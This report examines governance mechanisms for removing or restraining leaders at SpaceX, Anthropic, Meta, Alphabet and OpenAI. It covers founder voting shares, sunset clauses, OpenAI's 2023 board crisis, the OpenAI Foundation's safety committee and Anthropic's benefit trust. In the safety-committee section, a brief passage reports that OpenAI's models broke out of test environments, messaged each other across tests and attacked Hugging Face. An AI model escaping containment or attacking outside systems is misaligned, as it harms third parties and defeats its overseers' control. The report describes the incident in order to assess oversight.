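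That same month Redstone, who was about to turn 93, removed Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, from the trust that would control his votes if he died or lost capacity. Dauman sued, alleging that Redstone was incompetent and that his daughter, Shari Redstone, was manipulating him, which she denied. In June National Amusements moved to replace five of Viacom's directors. The two sides settled in August, before any court had ruled on whether Redstone was fit to vote the shares, and Dauman left the company.

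Sumner Redstone already had a trust with named successors, which is more planning than many founders do. The trust didn't settle who would control his shares, because the trustees could take over only once he was found to have lost capacity, and the people disputing his capacity were those with the most to gain or lose. A better clause would name the doctors who decide, set a deadline, and specify who votes the shares in the meantime.

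Two years later, in a dispute with the Redstones over a merger, the directors of CBS voted to dilute the family's control by issuing new voting shares to every shareholder. This would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to around 20%. National Amusements rewrote the company's bylaws to block the directors, and a settlement left the family in control.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders could not have relied on ten-vote shares to keep control for long. By Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven co-founders in the voting group owns about 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. Together they own about 10%, barely above the 9.1% threshold for a majority at ten votes per share. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and about 17% of the votes.

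A single Class F share guarantees Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, however few other shares they own. They hold it through a jointly owned company called the Founder LLC. The share pays nothing, and new share issues cannot dilute it, so Anthropic's board could not dilute the founders' vote as the CBS directors tried to do with their controlling shareholder.

The Class F share has no control over the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who make up a majority of the board, and Anthropic reserves votes on certain limited matters for a separate class of employee shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah hold the Class F vote as a group, and if most of the continuing founders can't agree, the share generally follows the public shareholders' vote, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO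 reveals who will really control Claude*. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, is not in the group.

If Dario Amodei were in a coma, the other six could vote the Class F share without him, and the board could appoint a new chief executive. If he became erratic but remained legally competent, he would still be only one of the seven people who control the share, and they could not use it alone to replace the majority of directors that the trust elects. This is a large improvement on SpaceX, where the outcome in both situations depends on one man's shares.

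The structure is weaker against a problem that affects several founders at once. Two of the seven are siblings, who serve as chief executive and as president and chair of the board, and all seven built the company together. Four of them could stand by an unfit colleague out of loyalty, or yield to the same outside pressure. If they did, their share would decide every general vote. The trust would have to resist them, and Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it.

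Departures would concentrate the power further. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. With exactly three left, two would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes. The condition depends on the number of members, not on whether they are fit or paying attention. A founder who had lost interest years earlier could keep the share in existence by remaining a member.

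### Meta and Alphabet

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held roughly 13% of Meta's shares and about 61% of its votes, close to what the formula gives for ten-vote stock. When the company, then named Facebook, went public in 2012, he had 57% of the votes, but about half of those came from early investors and colleagues who had given him irrevocable proxies, meaning permission to vote their shares that they could not withdraw. Such a proxy can keep a controller in place even after the people who granted it lose confidence in him.

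Facebook warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen. Meta has since told investors that he takes part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational flying, which carry a risk of serious injury and death. If he were incapacitated, Meta's board could appoint a new chief executive without his votes, but whoever had authority over his shares could later replace the board. If he were erratic but still legally competent, he could replace the board himself. Meta says in its annual reports that he owes duties to all shareholders as a director and officer, but may vote in his own interest as a shareholder.

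Meta came close to adopting a partial remedy. In 2016 it proposed issuing non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep control. In return, his high-vote shares would have lost their extra votes if he resigned from leadership or the board dismissed him for cause. Shareholders sued over the new shares, and in 2017 the company dropped the plan, including the limit on his control.

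Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 52% of Alphabet's votes in 2025, with Page holding slightly more, so neither controls the company alone. If one became erratic, the other could join the remaining shareholders to outvote him. When a founder dies, his high-vote shares become ordinary ones, although he may leave his votes to the other founder for up to nine months. After that, the survivor would have about a third of the votes and would need other shareholders' support for a majority. Incapacity is harder to deal with because it does not itself trigger this conversion. A transfer can also trigger conversion, but lawyers might argue over whether a guardian who took over a founder's votes had received one.

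Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, so its board can deal with an unfit chief executive without first defeating him in a vote. The founders' combined majority of votes could protect him only if both backed him.

| Company | Who holds the majority | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | Transfer of his Class B shares; no expiry date |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% | Fewer than three left in their company for 90 days |
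| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Sale or conversion of enough of his shares; no expiry date |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together, about 52% | Death of either, after up to nine months; sale of enough shares |

### Clauses that end founder control

A sunset clause cancels a founder's extra votes. It may take effect on a set date, when the founder's ownership falls below some level, or after an event such as death or departure. When the video-call company Zoom went public in 2019, its terms said that high-vote shares would become ordinary ones after 15 years, or within months if the founder, Eric Yuan, died, became incapacitated or stopped working for the company.

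The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in June 2026 that SpaceX had set no date for extra votes to end. In its letter to the company, CII (2026) asked for them to end within seven years of a listing, unless the holders of each class of shares voted to extend them.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), doubt that anyone can choose in advance the right date for a founder's voting control to end. Under a seven-year limit, a founder may lose control when he is at his best, and he may spend the sixth year protecting himself or selling the company. They are more sympathetic to clauses that end control after a specified event.

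Clauses that end a founder's extra votes after a specified event have a serious gap when the concern is fitness. Death is easy to verify and doctors can usually confirm a coma, but no ordinary clause ends a founder's votes because his judgement has become erratic. Such a clause would require somebody to make that finding, and the founder would use all his votes to contest it. A fixed end date requires no finding about the person, but it can be years away. If SpaceX had adopted a seven-year limit at its listing, Musk could have kept his extra votes until 2033.

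### What happens to multi-class companies as they age

Researchers have mostly measured how founder control affects investors. That effect is hard to isolate because companies choose their share structures, and the founders of promising companies can demand more votes. Dhruv Aggarwal, Ofer Eldar, Yael Hochberg and Lubomir Litov, in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2022), attribute much of the recent growth in dual-class IPOs to this bargaining power, since founders who can easily raise private money can list on their own terms.

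In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick assembled a nearly complete list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders' voting power in these companies differs from their financial stake, so they could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger financial stake and less when insiders had more votes. To check that low value had not caused the voting structure, they also used predictors of dual-class status that should have little to do with performance, such as whether a company was named after its founder. These estimates were similar but had weaker statistical support.

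The valuation of dual-class companies seems to depend a good deal on how long they have been listed. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and followed both from their listings. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations relative to their assets, but on average lost this advantage within about six to nine years. The early premium may depend on the period, because Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter found a discount from the first day in *What's in a Vote?* (2008), which studied companies that listed in the 1990s. They also found that some kinds of chief-executive turnover were rarer at dual-class companies, which is more relevant to fitness for duty than share prices are.

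In a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented the best-known comparison of dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses, which set an expiry date for the structure. His staff examined 157 dual-class listings over 15 years, 71 with a sunset clause and 86 without. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent structures traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. Valuations rose at the few companies that gave up dual-class shares voluntarily. Founders who accept a sunset may be better managers anyway, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the clause.

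Ritter's figures support the case for founder control. Lichtenberg reports that, in data going back to 1980, dual-class technology companies had returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks three years after listing, while single-class ones had returned 2.4 points less. This is consistent with the findings of Cremers and colleagues, since three years is well within the period in which they found a premium. However, a few very successful companies can raise an average like this one.

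None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. Founder control appears to cost investors least in the first few years after a listing, but SpaceX and Anthropic may make their most dangerous decisions in those years. An investor could rationally accept the founder's voting control during that period even if the public would prefer a board that could stop him.

### The case for leaving founders in control

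Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make the strongest general defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that a founder may believe in a plan whose value she cannot yet prove to anyone else. If investors can remove her before the plan is complete, they may mistake a slow start for failure and stop a project that would have made them all money. Henry Ford's early backers, for example, lost patience while he kept refining his cars, and he succeeded only later, at a company he came to control. Goshen and Hamdani accept that a controller may also exploit investors, but they think founders and investors should be free to agree on how to balance these risks when the shares go on sale.

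Anthropic's founders have a related argument. An early copy of the company's filing described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Ordinary shareholders might punish a chief executive for a pause in releases like the one Amodei announced in November, because it costs the company revenue now and much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

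The argument for using founder control to protect a safety mission goes further than Goshen and Hamdani do. In their account, the founder's vision eventually pays off for the other shareholders too, but a safety mission might never do so. The argument therefore depends on the founders keeping certain values as well as being right about the business. The same 50.1% of the votes would protect them if they gave up the mission.

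In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but that this becomes less likely as he ages and the industry changes, while his reasons for keeping control remain. Suppose ending the extra votes would add $10 billion to a company's value, and the founder owns 5% of it. He would gain $500 million, so he would refuse if being in charge were worth more to him than that. With a smaller stake, he would have less financial reason to give up control. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to renew them.

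The co-founders' pledge to give away most of their shares reduces the chance that private wealth will sway their decisions, but it also means they would lose less money if they stayed too long.

A narrower reform would let founders keep their extra votes on strategy but suspend those votes on whether to remove the founder, or directors who had voted to remove the founder. Goshen and Hamdani's argument counts against even this reform, because investors who disliked a founder's plan could call it a sign of unfitness. But under SpaceX's rules, Musk also has the deciding vote on whether evidence about his own fitness is good enough.

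## Boards and trustees with the power to remove a leader

Few chief executives can veto their own dismissal, as Musk can. Most have a board of directors that can remove them quickly and without giving a reason. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned as chief executive five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

### How a board dismisses a chief executive

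A company's bylaws set out who can call a special board meeting, often the chair or any two directors, and how much notice directors must get. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, a majority of the directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors could meet and three of them could dismiss the chief executive, unless the company's rules required a larger quorum or majority.

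A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving anything against him. His contract may promise him a large payment if the board dismisses him without "cause", which usually means something like fraud or a serious crime, but it can't keep him in the job. In *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business, the law professor David Schizer testified as an expert that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive if it decides he is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

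Boards find it harder to get good information about a chief executive than to vote to remove one. Outside directors may meet the company's staff only a few times a year, often in presentations that the chief executive has approved. They depend on auditors, the company's lawyers, a complaints line or a senior colleague willing to talk privately to learn anything the chief executive would rather they didn't know.

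A board that dismisses a chief executive needs somebody to take over the same day, because staff, banks and customers have to know whose instructions count. Dismissal doesn't normally remove the chief executive from the board, since usually only shareholders can remove a director. OpenAI was an exception in 2023 because a nonprofit with no shareholders controlled the business, and its directors could remove one another.

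### The evidence against Altman

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Several other directors had recently left. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), Sutskever testified that he had by then been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

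Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email in case it leaked, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. A second memo criticised Brockman.

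Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati had already complained to Altman directly. In a September 2022 document, she told him that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others.

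Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. For example, he had written that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. (Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has denied that the firm fired Altman.) The memo named several employees whom the directors might want to question, but Sutskever knew of no attempt to do so. Asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

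One of the more checkable allegations concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department thought the model didn't need review by the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether this was true, she answered "No" and said she had confirmed that Altman and Jason Kwon, who led the department, were giving different accounts, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026). Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

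The directors had stronger evidence about what Altman had failed to tell them, because they had been there. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that board members had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner told the court that no single event had caused the dismissal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

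Altman disputes this. He testified that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). While cross-examining Altman, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying or misleading people. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman disagreed with them, called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

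Several people in the case had reasons to slant their accounts. Musk owns a competitor, and Zilis works for its sister company and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company. But ABC7 News reports that Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot of money by discrediting its chief executive. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the charity, so it did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

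### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. Altman testified that when they told him, they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. According to Lopatto and Field's courtroom notes, he warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

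The public learned no more than Altman had. In their statement on Friday, quoted in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day.

By Saturday, reporters were hearing that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. In his deposition, Sutskever said that he firmly opposed the idea and that the other directors were more favourable to it. He said he did not know which side had proposed it, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

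On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. From that evening until Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. She told him the directors were convinced he should go, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. OpenAI's employees then published a letter demanding that the board reinstate both men and resign. They threatened to follow the two to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures that day, from a staff of 700. Field puts the later total above 750, so the company must have employed more than 700 people. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever signed too, and later testified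 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Brockman also came back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined him as chair of the board, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return, and testified that he wanted a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". But he lost his own board seat, at least for a while, and agreed to an outside investigation.

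Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, said that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about safety or finances. It found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. Still, the two owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, and outsiders can't check the conclusions because OpenAI published only the summary.

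### Why the dismissal did not last

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the other three still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They had legal control of the organization but gave way because other people controlled nearly everything that made it valuable.

The outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, which left them free to judge Altman but gave them little to offer anyone. They would have been in the strongest position if others had believed they were willing to let the company collapse. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not agree in this case. Once the executives knew the directors disagreed about how much damage to accept, they had good reason to keep up the pressure.

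The employees had a great deal to lose. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it might not go ahead without Altman. Each employee's decision also depended on what everyone else did. Consider an engineer whose shares would be worth $1.5 million if Altman stayed away but all her colleagues remained, and only $100,000 if they all left. If the value fell steadily in between, then after a fraction *x* of the staff had left, her shares would be worth, in millions of dollars,

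1.5 − 1.4*x*

She would do better to leave once this fell below *w*, the value of her best offer elsewhere, which happens when

*x* > (1.5 − *w*) / 1.4

If the best offer the employee could find on her own were worth $300,000, she would stay until about 86% of her colleagues had left. With an offer worth $1 million, she would leave once about 36% had. The amounts are invented, but they illustrate why a standing offer to the whole staff could matter so much. The public letter then showed everyone how many others were ready to leave.

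An employee whose shares would regain their full value if Altman returned would have a reason to sign the letter whether or not she meant to leave. Signing was easy and did not commit anyone to going, so the letter is a poor measure of how many people would have left. It is an even poorer measure of whether they thought Altman was honest, since the board had given them no evidence to judge that by.

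Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had no vote on its board, but it supplied the company's computers and had rights to use its technology. It could therefore plausibly have rebuilt much of the company under Altman, while an ordinary competitor might only have hired some of the staff. Microsoft would have preferred to protect its existing investment, but rebuilding gave it a tolerable alternative that the directors lacked.

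The directors had also chosen a successor who didn't want the removal they were asking her to defend. Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and feared OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". In Field's account of the trial, Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors could have discovered her reluctance by asking her beforehand whether she would publicly support the decision.

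The directors had some reason to act quickly and quietly. Toner had published an article that Sutskever considered close to inappropriate for a director. He had recently discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he had supported her leaving. Without her, Altman's opponents would have had a majority of three to two, and they would have lost it if one of them had changed their mind. But because the directors told so few people, they couldn't test the evidence properly or prepare staff and investors.

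Suspending Altman on full pay while an outside firm investigated might have worked better. The directors would still have needed an interim leader the staff trusted. But they could have asked employees to wait for findings, which is much less to ask than accepting an unexplained dismissal.

### When everyone believes the leader is irreplaceable

Altman had no direct shareholding in OpenAI, so his power did not come from votes. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) argue in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* that such power can come from investors' belief that one person is essential to a company's success, which makes it hard for even truly independent directors to challenge that person or punish misconduct. Adding more independent directors may not help, because the shareholders they serve also want the chief executive to stay.

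OpenAI's directors faced this pressure from employees and Microsoft in 2023, even though not serving shareholders should have protected them from it.

Hamdani and Kastiel think a superstar chief executive's power has limits. It tends to vanish when investors lose faith in the chief executive, and boards are likely to intervene when they expect the harm to exceed the value that only that person adds. But investors mostly count harm to the company. Suppose a chief executive adds $50 billion to an AI developer's value, and his carelessness creates risks with an expected cost of $10 billion to the company and $500 billion to everybody else. Investors thinking only of their returns would keep him. Hamdani and Kastiel likewise expect shareholders to tolerate a superstar's misconduct towards outsiders if it doesn't much reduce the company's value.

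The belief that someone is irreplaceable can also outlast the performance that justified it. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) studied chief executives who had won prestigious business awards. After winning, they performed worse than they had before and worse than similar executives who had not won. They also received more pay and spent more time on outside activities such as writing books. These effects were strongest at companies with weak governance. The comparison with similar executives makes it less likely that the whole decline was the normal drop after an unusually good year.

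Judges have begun to recognise this kind of power. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a Delaware court treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder for the purposes of his pay deal, although he owned far less than half of the company. The court drew on Hamdani and Kastiel's article (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in 2025. This sort of ruling helps shareholders challenge a deal that favours a powerful chief executive, but it doesn't help directors keep the staff after dismissing one.

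Employees can reverse a dismissal even without valuable shares or a rival's offer. In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, during a family feud. Here too, the board could not replace the staff fast enough to keep the business running. Workers stopped deliveries and customers stayed away until Demoulas returned in August, after agreeing to pay more than $1.5 billion for the shares of the relatives who opposed him.

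### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power to choose and remove the directors of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the reorganisation a major loss for the public, has checked how well OpenAI is honouring the concessions.

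The conditions give a large role to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of the four directors leading it, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the company made it independent of management, put the computer scientist Zico Kolter in charge, and gave it authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in The Verge. The committee is now part of the Foundation and can require precautions, including halting a release.

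Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that anyone at OpenAI can slow a launch without the chief executive's permission. But the testimony doesn't establish how long the delays lasted or how badly management wanted those models out, so it can't show what would happen if Altman strongly objected.

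The committee can act only on problems it hears about. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests messaging each other as early as May. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack in July, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had warned the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business.

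| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them | In force; OpenAI has yet to confirm that this would survive a stock-market listing |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | In the charter; Not For Private Gain questions whether the business complies |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Kolter has testified to two formal delays |
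| Within a year, a second Foundation director stays off the board of the business | Met in September by Paul Christiano's appointment |
| The business gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No public sign of staff for oversight |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker rights | No known occasion for it |

In September 2026 Kolter and nine others sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the other nine also sat on the board of the business. The Foundation then announced that it had added Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the business. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he probably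 did not join just to approve what management wants.

His appointment could make it slightly easier to remove Altman. If every director voted and a simple majority decided, the board of the business would need five votes out of nine to remove him. The Foundation could instead replace the directors of the business with people willing to remove him, which would take six votes out of 11. If Kolter and Christiano voted for this, the Foundation would need four more votes from the nine directors who serve on both boards. That is one fewer than the business's board would need from them, but the plan would still fail if at least six of the nine supported Altman.

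Altman votes on both boards unless he recuses himself. When Molo asked him at the trial whether he could imagine firing himself, he answered, "I have no current plans to do so", according to Lopatto and Field. Several of his fellow directors have business ties to OpenAI. Two who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run large financial firms that are OpenAI customers. A director whose firm relies on OpenAI has an extra reason to avoid a crisis there, though these ties don't prove that anyone would vote dishonestly.

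The Foundation also has more to lose than the old nonprofit did. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the business at roughly $190 billion to $220 billion, so if a dismissal cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on charity. The charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits when they decide on safety and security, but OpenAI has not publicly defined either term. If removing an untrustworthy chief executive doesn't count as a safety or security decision, directors could weigh the financial damage.

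Although the attorneys general cannot vote to dismiss Altman, they can question the leaders of both organisations at regular meetings. Under the notice rule, they also have three weeks to object before the Foundation gives up its power. Nobody outside the company had a comparable role in 2023.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. It is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to enrich named beneficiaries. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company, so management can influence the choice but not control it. Because so few people are involved, the trustees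 could come to resemble one another.

The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove certain directors. At first it could fill one seat, then more in stages, until it could fill a majority. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, whom Hamdani and Kastiel list as a superstar chief executive.

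The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the trust-elected directors to do it, or replace them with others who would. When all four of the trust's seats on the seven-member board are filled, its directors can outvote the other three. But one of those seats was vacant in October 2026, so Amodei's tie-breaking vote could have kept him in his job even if all three trust-elected directors opposed him, unless conflict-of-interest rules barred him from voting. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

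Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the supermajority required would grow as the trust gained seats. The company defended this as a way to correct an experimental design. The provision also means that trustees who confronted management might have to prevail first on the board and then among shareholders. The founders' special share makes it harder to prevail among shareholders. No attorney general has negotiated conditions like OpenAI's to protect the trust.

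The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, blocked a release or overruled Anthropic's management. The trustees may have had no reason to, or may have won arguments in private. Since April 2026 they have had a right to regular briefings, so a lack of information would now be a weaker excuse for inaction.

If the trust's directors did dismiss Amodei, they would face some of the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board. Many employees own shares. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, supply its computing power, and develop AI themselves, so they could hire its staff. Microsoft was in a similar position with OpenAI in 2023. The directors would have the advantage that several of Anthropic's other co-founders could take over with the staff's confidence, although the most senior of them, the company's president, is Amodei's sister.

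## Investors, lenders, insurers and securities rules

Sam Altman got his job back in 2023 partly because OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had money at stake. But financial pressure can also weaken a leader's position, since even a founder who holds most of the votes may need cash that only outsiders can provide.

### What each kind of pressure can force

| Channel | What triggers it | What it can force |
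|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Investors lose confidence | A lower price, which makes raising money and paying staff in shares more expensive |
| Refusing new capital | The company needs cash | Almost any concession, if nobody else will pay |
| Key-person clause in a fund | A named manager dies, leaves or stops working full time | A halt to new investments until the fund's investors accept a replacement |
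| Key-person clause in a loan | A named executive leaves the post | Early repayment or new terms |
| Key-person insurance | Death, and sometimes disability | A payment to the company |
| Shareholder suit | A misleading statement, or a breach of the directors' duties | Damages, and occasionally changes to the board |
| Disclosure rules | A listed event, such as a resignation, or a statement that would otherwise mislead | Publication, fines, and in serious cases a ban from running listed companies |

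The key-person clause in a private investment fund comes closest to suspending someone from duty. Investors often can't withdraw their money for ten years, so the clause names the managers they are relying on. If one of those managers stops working, the fund automatically stops making new investments, and any argument about a replacement comes later. But the usual triggers concern absence, so a manager who came in every day and made wild decisions would not set off the clause.

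Lenders write key-person clauses into loans because they fear losing a leader, but these clauses can also protect an unfit leader by making dismissal more expensive for the board. The clothing company American Apparel ousted its founder, Dov Charney, in June 2014 over alleged misconduct, which he denied. His removal breached the terms of a loan of about $10 million from the investment firm Lion Capital, which demanded immediate repayment.

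Key-person insurance pays the company if an executive dies. The insurer usually requires a medical examination first, one of the few times an outsider checks a chief executive's health. But the examination happens only once, and its purpose is to estimate how long the executive will live rather than how well he makes decisions. The payouts are also small for frontier AI companies. The largest publicly known life policies pay about $250 million, while 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing was $15 billion.

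Insurers also cover directors against lawsuits, and can charge more if they dislike how a company is run. In 2019 Tesla considered the quotes it received too high, so Elon Musk personally provided the cover for a year. The directors responsible for supervising him therefore relied on him for protection, though Tesla said this did not compromise their independence.

Shareholders' ability to sue varies widely. SpaceX can require a 3% stake before anyone sues on the company's behalf. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. If such a company is listed on a stock exchange, shareholders need only about $2 million of its stock between them to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. People who own no shares can't bring that suit, and the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

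American public companies must report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but no rule specifically requires them to report an illness. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. A company that says its chief executive has a cold when the illness is cancer risks a fraud case. Saying nothing is usually safer for the company, but it leaves investors less informed.

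### What happens to the shares when a leader dies

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They first look at earlier trading to see how the company's shares normally move with the market. If *m* is the market's return on a given day, the expected return on the shares is

α + β*m*

where β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market and α is their average return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return *r* minus the expected one:

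*r* − (α + β*m*)

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the market falls 2% on the day a chief executive dies, the shares should fall 3% anyway. If they fall 8%, the abnormal return is −5%. Adding up several days of abnormal returns allows for news that takes time to spread.

The method needs events that investors did not expect and that did not coincide with other news. Sudden deaths meet these conditions much better than resignations, which rarely qualify. For instance, Nvidia's shares were already well below their October record when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026.

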